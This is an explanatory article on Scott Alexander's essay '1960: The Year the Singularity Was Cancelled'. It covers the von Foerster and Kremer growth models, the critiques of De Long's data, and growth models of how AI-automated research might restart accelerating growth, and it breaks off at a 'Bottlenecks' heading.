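# Scott Alexander's "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled": its argument, its critics and its readers

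## What the essay argued, and the two models behind it

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* is an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about why the growth of the world's population and economy sped up for thousands of years and then stopped speeding up. Alexander published it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 22 April 2019. It came out of a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Alexander credits with "most of the good ideas" while taking responsibility for the errors. At the top, Alexander labels the essay "very speculative, especially Parts 3 and 4", which cover the Industrial Revolution and AI respectively. The warning applies less to the first half, where he sets out a theory of population and applies it to the economy. In most of what follows, "singularity" means only the date at which a formula for growth reaches infinity.

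Alexander argues that for most of history, more people produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. This population-ideas loop made growth accelerate until both population and gross world product (the world economy's total yearly output, adjusted for inflation) seemed to be heading for infinity in the early 21st century. Around 1960 the acceleration stopped. Alexander blames the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanies development. Rich societies no longer turned extra output into extra children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. Machines replaced some of the missing labour, but "tractors can't invent things". An AI that could do research might restore the loop, because money would then buy researchers.

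Two models underlie the essay's argument. One, which Alexander names, comes from a 1960 paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. The other comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which Alexander never mentions, although it contains the mechanism he relies on most.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double, stays the same. It grows hyperbolically when the percentage rate rises with its size, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

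Alexander's example on Slate Star Codex starts with 100 million people in AD 1. The population takes 1,000 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A table compares this with a population that starts at the same size but grows exponentially, doubling every 1,000 years.

| Year | Exponential (millions) | Hyperbolic (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 100 | 100 |
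| 1000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1500 | 283 | 400 |
| 1750 | 336 | 800 |
| 1875 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 2000 | 400 | infinite |

The last entry follows from adding up the doubling times. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on gets arbitrarily close to 2,000 but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit in before about AD 2000. An exponential curve also gets steeper forever, but its value is finite at every date.

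A quicker way to produce the hyperbolic column is to divide 200 billion by the number of years left until 2000. Von Foerster's team found nearly the same formula in the historical record, with the end date a quarter of a century later.

### Von Foerster's coalition against nature

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in *Science* in November 1960. It begins with an imagined paradise without hazards or hunger, where every individual reproduces at a fixed rate and has a fixed life span. The difference between births and deaths per head is a constant, *a*, and the population *N* grows exponentially.

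Biologists usually correct this picture by making *a* fall as *N* rises, since crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. Growth then traces an S-shaped curve and levels off, which is roughly how fruit flies behave in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. Von Foerster's team turned the correction round for human beings. Creatures that cannot communicate have to compete with one another. People can talk, and so they can form coalitions, and if the coalitions grow large enough the whole species plays as a single player in a two-person game with nature as the opponent. A bigger coalition is better at fending off hazards and may even improve living conditions. So *a* should go up with *N*. The team wrote this, "tentatively", as

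a = a₀ N^(1/k)

where a₀ and *k* are constants that only data can settle. Putting this into the ordinary growth equation, dN/dt = aN, and integrating gives

N = K / τ^k

Here τ is the number of years left until the singularity, and *K* is a constant that combines a₀ and *k*. If *k* is 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, and population is inversely proportional to the time remaining. The doubling time is then always half the years left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

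To test the formula, the team gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that looked like copies of others. A least-squares fit gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a singularity at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent.

That is a close fit for a formula with three constants covering two thousand years, but it somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy. The team took many of its figures from almanacs and encyclopaedias, and later estimates differ. For AD 1 the formula gives about 95 million people, while Kremer's table has 170 million. For the year 1000 it gives about 187 million against his 265 million. By 1800 the two are within a tenth of each other. Alexander also claims more than the test showed when he says the equation tracked population "near-perfectly from the Stone Age",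 since the oldest estimate in the test is for the time of Christ. Von Foerster's team did run the curve back a million years, where it gives 200,000 people, but only as a bit of fun.

The precise day was also a joke. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, far too wide to single out a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Contemporaries also understood that the infinity was not a literal forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a 1960 report on the paper, explained that von Foerster wanted an attention-getting way to show that accelerating growth must end in trouble. His remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to about two children, for instance by taxing larger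 ones heavily. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, likewise takes the paper as the tongue-in-cheek work of a scientist whose real interest was in self-regulating systems. Alexander knew all this, and his essay twice calls the prediction a kind of joke.

The predicted day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive by the count in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Alexander has population leaving the hyperbolic path in 1961, whereas Shendruk finds that the formula held until the 1990s. The dates differ because one reflects the growth rate and the other the total population. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at about 2 percent a year in Kremer's table, and then fell, whereas hyperbolic growth would have required it to keep rising. But population was already above the curve,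 which took decades to catch up. In 1990 there were still 5.33 billion people, compared with the formula's prediction of about 5.0 billion.

### Kremer's inventors

The word "coalition" gives a reason why a larger population might help, but it doesn't specify what the coalition does. Kremer replaced it with an economic model whose simplest form has three assumptions.

Output comes first. With the amount of land fixed, total output *Y* depends on the level of technology *A* and the number of people *p*:

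Y = A p^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person, A p^(α−1), falls as population rises.

Then comes population. The economy is Malthusian, meaning that extra people absorb any extra output. When income is above a certain level ȳ the population grows, and when income is below it the population shrinks. One can think of ȳ as subsistence, although Kremer notes that it need not be the bare physical minimum. In the simple model the adjustment is immediate, so income always equals ȳ, and the number of people that a given technology can support is

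p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The third assumption is about ideas. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions. An invention also costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million, a property that economists call nonrivalry. Technology then grows at the percentage rate

(growth rate of A) = g p

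where *g* is research productivity per person.

What remains is to combine them. The formula for *p* implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. (If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.) Hence

(growth rate of p) = g p / (1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to exactly 1. His team's estimate from the data was 0.990 ± 0.009, a range that ends just below 1. Kremer points out in a footnote that the equation would produce infinite population in finite time without the demographic transition, which a fuller version of the model includes. People cannot multiply without limit, so technology eventually grows faster than population, income slowly rises, and at high incomes birth rates fall.

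Few of the model's parts were new, and the paper carefully credits their sources. The idea that more people means more inventors came from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, and the economist Ronald Lee had built a similar combined model in 1988. Kremer writes that von Foerster's team had no explicit economic model, adding that "they were electrical engineers, not economists".

The model's prediction applies to groups that share one stock of ideas. For most purposes that means the whole world, which leaves only one case to study. Because ideas cross borders, the model does not imply that populous countries should be richer or more inventive than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, thanks to institutions and skills that let it use what others had invented.

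Around 10,000 BC, melting ice at the end of the last ice age raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions then had almost no contact for more than eleven thousand years. If they began with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most inventors, and its technology should have advanced fastest. Kremer also compared these regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

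| Region | Land (million km²) | People | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World led, and the Americas came next, with the agriculture, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australia had hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the means of making fire. If size had no effect, the chance of the four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Adding the island as a fifth case lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

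Kremer also used the model to estimate population densities, under assumptions he calls "heroic". He gave every region the same density in 10,000 BC, about 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the value of g/(1−α) that makes the model match the Old World's density in 1500. The model then gives 0.031 for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia, which is about right, since density in both places had barely changed in eleven millennia. For the Americas it gives 0.056, less than a sixth of the true figure. Different guesses about the starting population, with sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, raise that to about 0.2.

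This is decent evidence that size mattered, but weaker evidence for why. The odds of 1 in 24 count against the view that technology advances independently of population, but they don't separate the effect of having more inventors from the effects of everything else that comes with a large landmass. When a reader on Slate Star Codex recalled this test from an economics class, Alexander replied that it fitted the geographer Jared Diamond's theory that Eurasia was one big intermingling system. Another commenter summarised Diamond as arguing that crops from the Middle East could spread east and west at similar latitudes, and that dense, specialised societies followed. On that account, geography could explain both the large population and the advanced technology, and four regions are too few to tell the explanations apart.

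### What Alexander did with the two models

Alexander explains the theory with a story about an island where everyone lives on coconuts. The trees feed 100 people, and any more would starve. If the islanders discover a better way to farm coconuts, the island can hold 200. So population rises only as fast as technology, and technology depends on people, each of whom has some chance of making a discovery. This is Kremer's model with α set to zero, because Alexander assumes that extra labour adds nothing to output. Population and technology therefore grow at the same rate.

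But the essay attributes all of it to von Foerster. Alexander writes that von Foerster's model reduced the causes of technological advance to one, "people". The 1960 paper has no inventors in it. After fitting the equation, von Foerster's team remarks that people have always managed to develop whatever technology they needed to feed themselves, but this is a comment on how smooth the graph looks, and no term in the equation corresponds to it. A commenter called cole_haus supplied the missing reference, describing Kremer's paper as "extremely relevant" and quoting its abstract.

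Something similar may have happened with a second idea, Christiano's theory of how England escaped the Malthusian economy after 1650. Alexander reports the theory, which is that technology had begun to advance faster than any population can grow. Kremer had derived the same turning point in the fuller version of his model, though Christiano may well have arrived at it independently.

The slip over von Foerster matters because the two models have different consequences. In von Foerster's model, a larger population raises its own growth rate. The model includes neither output nor a separate stock of ideas, so it implies nothing about the economy when people decide to have fewer children. Only the inventor mechanism connects the number of people to the pace of technology. Alexander relies on that connection to argue that falling birth rates slowed the economy, and to suggest that AI researchers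 could stand in for human ones. A good fit to population figures supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show what caused it. Evidence from the isolated regions bears more directly on whether larger populations produce faster technological change, but the essay leaves it out.

Alexander also seems to have borrowed one of the 1960 paper's jokes. Von Foerster's team calculated that Charlemagne, given their equation and the population figures available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I would have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. In Alexander's version, an ancient Egyptian, a Roman, a medieval Burgundian, a Victorian Englishman and a Stalinist Russian forecast gross world product instead of population, and all of them arrive at a date in the early 21st century.

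The original joke is the more modest of the two. Its monarchs already have the equation and only need to fill in the constants, and their errors are large at first and shrink as the data improve. Alexander allows his forecasters to be off by "a century or two now and then, but never more than that". Eterevsky, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, called the claim simply wrong because nobody in the Middle Ages would have had enough data, and perhaps nobody in the 19th century either. Von Foerster's own figures give the objection some support, since an error of 300 years would have let Charlemagne put doomsday anywhere between the 18th century and the 24th.

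## Whether one accelerating trend ran until 1960

The essay's central exhibit is a graph of how long the world economy took to double, starting from each of a series of dates. If one hyperbolic trend governed history, the doubling time should keep shrinking as the economy grows. Alexander took his output figures from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), a short paper by the Berkeley economist J. Bradford De Long. Averaged over long periods, they give these doubling times:

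| Period | Average doubling time of world output (years) |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 10,700 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 1,100 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 650 |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,070 |
| 1000–1500 | 680 |
| 1500–1700 | 260 |
| 1700–1800 | 123 |
| 1800–1900 | 60 |
| 1900–1950 | 36 |
| 1950–1970 | 15 |
| 1970–2000 | 21 |

The doubling time fell about seven-hundredfold and then stopped falling, which is roughly what the essay claims. If growth had been exponential, the doubling time would have been the same in every row.

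The trend was less regular than Alexander's "near-perfect straight line", though. In the first millennium AD the doubling time got longer, and between 1100 and 1300 output shrank by almost a fifth. A commenter on the essay's copy on the forum LessWrong noticed that the graph left out many of these points. On Slate Star Codex, Christophe Biocca recalculated the growth rates and remarked that one could also date the cancellation to AD 200, 1250 or 1340, since the trend resumed each time.

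If size drives growth, a pause should be measured by how much the economy grows during it, not by how many years it lasts. That makes the last sixty years harder to dismiss. World output didn't quite double between AD 1 and 1000, but it nearly tripled between 1970 and 2000, and the doubling time still didn't fall.

### The Industrial Revolution and Roodman's test

Christiano also concluded from the curve that the Industrial Revolution was no break in total output. In his view, the world economy was already accelerating along a hyperbola and kept doing so, but the extra output, which had previously fed more people, now raised income per person. De Long's figures fit this description. Between 1500 and 1750, population grew by 69 percent and income per person by 29 percent, whereas in the 20th century population rose about fourfold and income per person almost fivefold. Alexander called the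 idea "fascinating and provocative" but warned that it depended on eyeballing heavily transformed graphs and dismissing outliers.

A proper statistical test came a year later. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + random shocks

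where *y* is gross world product, *s* sets the pace, and δ is a steady gain or loss unrelated to size. The exponent *B* measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If it is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model. With any *B* above zero, the first term alone sends *y* to infinity at a finite date. The shocks feed into everything that follows them, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole later path by centuries.

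Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the size of the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never arrives is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman thinks the model describes the past well but that its forecast is impossible. He takes the forecast as a hint that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

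Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. This is weaker evidence of a good fit than it sounds, because the simulations vary enormously. In the plain-language account that Roodman wrote for his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one simulated economy explodes by 3000 BC and others have not exploded by AD 5000.

Roodman also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and using it to predict the next figure. When he fitted it to history up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 also fell above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included the earlier surge. Roodman concluded that 19th-century growth broke with the past. This counts against Christiano's claim, because the test was designed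 to tell ripples from breaks and it indicates that the Industrial Revolution was a break, although it looks like a ripple on a logarithmic graph.

The same test supports Alexander on the recent slowdown. All four figures since 1990 were lower than predicted. A simple hyperbola drawn through the whole series reaches $500 trillion of output in 2037. Output was $74 trillion in 2019, so reaching that level would take growth of about 11 percent a year. Between 2000 and 2019 the economy grew by less than 4 percent a year. The version of the paper that appeared online in May 2026 is still dated 2020, so its data stop before the pandemic.

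### Where the early figures come from

Nobody measured world output in 1000 BC. For dates since 1820, De Long used estimates of income per person by the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier dates he had only population estimates, which he took from Kremer.

To estimate past output from population figures, De Long looked at the period from the early 19th century to about the Second World War, when income and population growth rose together. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relation to earlier dates, using the population growth rate in 1500, for example, to estimate income per person in that year, then multiplying by the population to get total output. De Long acknowledged that the method is for readers who are "enough of a Malthusian" to think that the pre-war relation was no coincidence.

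So the early part of the curve reflects population growth. In the series Alexander used, income per person rises only from $344 in 10,000 BC to $512 in 1500, while population rises from 4 million to 425 million. Almost all the growth in output comes from the increase in people, and De Long calculated the rest from population too.

Robert Jones, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, worked out from De Long's paper that De Long had assumed a link between population growth and income. Jones called the essay's conclusion circular because Alexander had used the result to show that economic growth depends on population growth. Alexander conceded part of this. He replied that the data could not prove that Malthus was right or that population growth causes economic growth. He said he had meant only that economic growth looks hyperbolic until 1960, which makes sense on a plausible model because population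 behaved the same way.

Jones replied that even this claimed too much. Before 1820, he said, we can say only that population looks hyperbolic, and that output does too *if* it tracked population. He also questioned extending a trend backwards from 1820 and then noting that it shows no jump at the Industrial Revolution.

Jones has the stronger argument, but it does limited damage to the essay. There are independent reasons to think that most people before 1800 lived near subsistence, and if they did, output must have roughly tracked population. However, the essay presents population and output as two curves with the same shape, when they are a single curve until 1820, so output before then isn't separate evidence for the trend. This weakens the claim about the Industrial Revolution more, because that claim needs an independent measure of output both before and after 1820. Roodman's series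 has a similar weakness, since its first entry is just 4 million people multiplied by $400 each.

### The choice of 2020

Alexander's graph has another problem at its modern end. Its horizontal axis shows the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. Alexander chose that date himself, calling 2020 "a random year" that kept negative numbers off the axis, whereas von Foerster's team had estimated their end date from the data.

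The choice of end date matters because the doubling time on any hyperbolic curve is proportional to the years left before that date. De Long's figures give a doubling time of 44 years for 1900–20. From that starting point, one can calculate and compare the doubling times that hyperbolas ending in 2020 and 2050 would predict for later periods. Roodman provides the actual figure for 2000–19, noting that output doubled between those years.

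| Period | Actual doubling time (years) | Predicted, ending in 2020 | Predicted, ending in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–20 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 1960s | 14 | 22 | 27 |
| 1980s | 22 | 14 | 20 |
| 1990s | 21 | 10 | 17 |
| 2000–19 | 19 | 4 | 13 |

If the trend's end date is 2020, growth in the 1990s was less than half as fast as predicted. Moving the end date to 2050 brings the 1980s close to the prediction and leaves growth in the 1990s only somewhat slower than predicted. The 1960s then fit the trend worst, because the economy doubled almost twice as fast as predicted.

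Two commenters in the original Slate Star Codex thread made this point. Orthonormal wrote that the trend's apparent end depended mostly on counting "years before 2020", and that counting back from 2050 instead might show the trend still going, apart from a postwar "blip of superfast growth" that wore off. Droodman, apparently Roodman himself, said the same more briefly.

Even with the later date, the trend doesn't fully fit the data. The years 1900–20 include a world war and are a slow starting point. Starting from 1875–1900 instead, when the doubling time was 35 years, even a hyperbola ending in 2050 predicts doubling times of 14 years for the 1980s and 12 for the 1990s. Every decade of steady growth also makes 2050 harder to defend, as the last row of the table suggests.

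When the LessWrong commenter redrew the graph with end dates of 2050 and 2100, Alexander replied with a graph by Christiano that has the logarithm of output on the horizontal axis and needs no end date. Alexander said it showed the same pattern.

This is a good reply, and De Long's numbers support it. In the 1990s the economy was about 13 times as large as in 1900–20. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, its doubling time should have fallen from 44 years to about 11, but it fell only to 21. An exponent of about 0.3 would fit that fall, but between the early 18th century and the early 20th the doubling time fell more than twice as steeply as that exponent implies. So the slowdown is not just an artefact of the year 2020.

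The reply doesn't settle the date of the slowdown. In De Long's figures, growth in the 1960s was among the fastest on record, with a doubling time of 14 years, and it slowed only after 1970. The essay dates the slowdown to 1960 because each point on its graph shows how long the economy took to double from that year onward. Doubling took about 15 years from 1950, 1955 and 1960, about 17 from 1965 and about 20 from 1970. The point for 1960 therefore covers growth up to 1975, so a slowdown in the 1970s appears on the graph a decade early.

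The end date also affects Alexander's ancient forecasters, who all predict infinity in the early 21st century. In 1000 BC, the years 2020 and 2100 were both about three thousand years away, and no forecaster could have told them apart using ancient data. The commenter deciusbrutus pointed out that a falling line on such a graph will point to whatever year the axis counts down to, even the year 100,000,000.

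### When population left the curve

Population gives a cleaner check than output because people are easier to count. Alexander says it left the hyperbolic path in 1961, but it kept growing faster than von Foerster's equation required until the mid-1970s. In the early 1960s the equation required growth of about 1.5 percent a year, while the population figures in De Long's table imply 2.0 percent.

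Even then, the world's population stayed above the equation's prediction until the mid-1990s. In 1980 there were about 4.45 billion people, against a predicted 3.97 billion. Umpleby records in *Papers on World Population* that he published a note in *Science* in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 2000 the prediction was 6.9 billion, but the actual population was between 6.1 and 6.3 billion.

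After that the equation failed quickly. For November 2025, a year before doomsday, it gives 179 billion people, more than twenty times the roughly 8.3 billion then alive. The essay is right that the population trend broke, but the data show no turning point in 1960, the year von Foerster published his equation.

### Separate eras, or too little data

The economist Robin Hanson had already described the same history as a sequence of exponential eras rather than one accelerating trend, in a 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. Growth holds a steady rate within each era and speeds up when a faster way of life replaces a slower one. His full paper of 2000, which also relied mainly on De Long's numbers, put the doubling time at roughly 224,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 6 for industry. Alexander had meant to include Christiano's rebuttal of Hanson, but left it out because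 he could not understand much of it.

In Hanson's account, there was never a single trend to cancel, and steady growth since the war is what we should expect in an industrial era. But in 1998 he put the current doubling time at 15 years, and his fitted model had it falling to about six, a figure the blog essay *Phase Shifts* also reports. Since then, the economy has taken about 20 years to double. The recent slowdown is therefore a puzzle for Hanson as well as for anyone who thinks growth was hyperbolic.

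His reading does not rule out a singularity either. Past transitions sped up growth at least a hundredfold, so another would bring doubling times of weeks. Roodman observes that a cascade of such revolutions would itself reach infinity in finite time.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned whether the data can support any of these shapes. He tested the hypothesis that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century, and cited Alexander's essay as a particularly clear summary of it. He found very little evidence for the hypothesis. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, so the ancient end of Alexander's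 graph rests on that paragraph too. Garfinkel trusted archaeological data sets somewhat more, and these, if anything, counted slightly against the hypothesis. He accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thought a one-off transition explained this at least as well as a long-standing trend.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. Strict proportionality means a *B* of exactly 1, and rejecting that doesn't rule out acceleration. Any positive *B* produces a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. The mathematics is correct and answers part of the critique, but it doesn't make the ancient figures more reliable. Roodman also allowed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, perhaps all of them now in the past.

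Christiano replied at length under Garfinkel's post. He argued that separate exponential eras need more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so they ought to fit better and deserve less credit when they do. He added that they fit badly after 1500, where the data are best. But he conceded that an error of a factor of two in the population estimate for AD 1 would eliminate the apparent acceleration between the ancient and medieval worlds, and he found an error that large quite plausible. He was provisionally persuaded that the data can't show whether growth had been accelerating much in the run-up to the Industrial Revolution, a much weaker position than saying the trend could have been plotted in ancient Egypt.

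## Whether a broken loop explains the slowdown, and whether AI could restart it

Alexander attributes the slowdown to a change in what a richer society does with its money. In the Malthusian economy, more money bought more food, which supported more people, some of whom became researchers. After the demographic transition, the money went into machines instead. Since "tractors can't invent things", money could then help research only by sending more people to college.

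In Kremer's fuller model, rising income ends the loop because it eventually lowers birth rates, partly because parents who earn more give up more income when they spend time on children. Kremer therefore treats the demographic transition as a normal result of growing rich, while Alexander lists it under what "went wrong" with von Foerster's prediction.

The two accounts also differ on timing. In Alexander's account, population and technology both stop accelerating around 1960. In Kremer's model, technology probably keeps accelerating for a while after population growth peaks, because the number of potential inventors is still rising.

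The slowdown that followed the 1960s is too large and too early for either account. By De Long's doubling times, world output grew about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and 3.2 percent in the 1980s. Over the same period, population growth fell only from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, which directly accounts for about a tenth of the drop. Slower population growth also can't have slowed output much by causing a shortage of inventors, since someone born in 1970 would hardly have started work in a laboratory before the 1990s, and world population was above von Foerster's curve until the middle of that decade. A broken loop better explains why growth has not started accelerating again since.

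### More researchers and harder ideas

Even that weaker claim faces an objection. The blog post *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) points out that the number of researchers in the United States multiplied after 1960, while productivity growth rose and fell only by small amounts. If inventors drive growth, growth should have sped up.

The usual reply is that ideas got harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. It found that effort had risen substantially while research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, had fallen sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. By the time of the study, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the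 early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, according to the summary of the results in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

Alexander had mentioned both trends in passing, saying that a growing share of people become researchers and that the low-hanging fruit gets picked. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* made the second trend the main explanation, suggesting that the easy discoveries ran out in 1960. But a steady decline in research productivity does not explain why the slowdown began when it did.

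An equation makes the disagreement more exact. Let *A* be the level of technology, as before, and *R* the research input, meaning the effort that goes into producing new ideas. With suitable units,

growth rate of A = R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is below 1, some of the extra effort duplicates other people's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposed an equation of this kind in 1992, and Kremer discusses it as a generalisation of his own. Kremer's simple model is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0.

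Suppose research input stays constant. Growth is then constant only if β is 0. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth fades. To hold growth steady, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, which gives

steady growth rate of A = (λ/β) × (growth rate of R)

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review by two Epoch AI researchers, takes a value of about 0.32 for λ/β from Bloom and colleagues. With that value, research input growing at 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of only about 1.3 percent a year. Doubling technology without slowing its growth requires nearly nine times the research input.

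On the evidence about ideas, Alexander's forecast of "constant, boring 2% GDP growth" is too optimistic. He writes that if the population stays the same, the growth rate should stay the same too. That is true only if β is 0. But the world's population has grown about 2.75-fold since 1960, so with β at 0 and research input proportional to population, technology should now be advancing nearly three times as fast as it was then. Alexander does define "the same" as "not growing hyperbolically", which allows for a population growing at a steady percentage rate. Such a population produces steady technological growth only if β is positive. In that case, growth fades once the population levels off, as he expects it to this century. Societies can delay this by making a larger share of people researchers, but that share can't exceed 100 percent.

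Estimates of how hard new ideas have become to find depend on what counts as research input. Kremer used the whole population. He assumed that technology grows by 2 percent a year and the population of the leading economies by 1 percent, and combined this with the long-run history to get λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, a ratio of 2. That is six times the ratio based on Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort directly. Research effort has grown much faster than population, so the same progress looks much harder to achieve when measured against it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other reasons critics dispute the finding that ideas are getting harder to find, including flawed measurement and the possibility that ideas are becoming easier to produce. The direction of the trend is therefore better established than its size, which matters a great deal when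 estimating AI's effect.

### What AI would change

Alexander proposes that AI would let money buy researchers again. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, he distinguished AI that helps researchers by a fixed amount from AI that lets money buy research without limit. Only the second kind could restore the loop. The first multiplies *R* once, so growth jumps and then, if β is positive and nothing else changes, fades again.

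Even unlimited buying might not be enough. Suppose AI does the research but a fixed number of people, *L*, still make the goods. Output is then Y = AL. If a constant share *c* of output goes into research, R = cAL, and

growth rate of A = (cAL)^λ A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates to infinity in finite time only if λ is greater than β. Better technology makes society richer, and the extra money buys more research, but that research must more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. It does with Kremer's exponents, but with a λ/β ratio of 0.32 it falls far short and growth fades. Alexander says that "hyperbolic growth is back on" as long as the computing power available for research rises with the amount of money. That condition holds in this case, but hyperbolic growth follows only if ideas are much easier to find than Bloom and colleagues' results suggest.

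The outcome changes if machines also make the goods. Let *K* be the number of machines, each able to replace a person, so that Y = AK. A share *s* of output goes into building more machines, and none of them wear out. The number of machines then grows at the rate sA. If a fixed share of them does research,

growth rate of A = constant × K^λ A^(−β) = constant × A × [K^λ / A^(1+β)]

The ratio in brackets settles down by itself. When it is high, technology grows quickly and brings it down. When it is low, the machines multiply faster than technology can keep up, and it rises. Once it is steady, K^λ and A^(1+β) must be growing at the same rate. The first grows at λsA and the second at (1+β) times the growth rate of *A*, so

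growth rate of A = λsA / (1+β)

The growth rate of technology is now proportional to its level. This relationship has the same form as Kremer's population equation, so technology reaches infinity at a finite date for any finite β. Ideas getting harder to find only delays that date. Suppose λ is 1 and the stock of machines is growing by 10 percent a year when the ratio settles. Technology then reaches infinity 10 years later if β is 0, and 41 years later if β is 3.1, roughly the value based on Bloom and colleagues.

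This result depends partly on the assumption that machines never wear out. If they wear out faster than they can build replacements, the stock shrinks and the process may never start.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general condition. Let *d* be the returns to machines, so that output is A K^d and doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^d. Growth explodes if

λ/β + d > 1

In the first case above, *d* is effectively 0 because only research input can grow, and in the second it is 1. With λ/β at 0.32, *d* must exceed 0.68. Copying every worker, machine and factory should double output, which would put *d* at 1, but land and energy can't all be copied. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true value is well above the threshold, at least for a while after full automation.

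Erdil and Besiroglu build on *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes Davidson's mechanism as a new loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. This is the loop Alexander suggested, worked out with growth models. Davidson defined explosive growth as annual growth in gross world product above 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave it a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. On a similar condition, they put the chance at about even.

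Explosive growth in this sense need not be hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu show that it could happen with technology frozen, if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that the computing needed to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year just by building more AI workers. The growth rate would be constant, so no singularity would follow. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, which is within the range of estimates, growth would not be that fast at 2023 prices.

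### Bottlenecks

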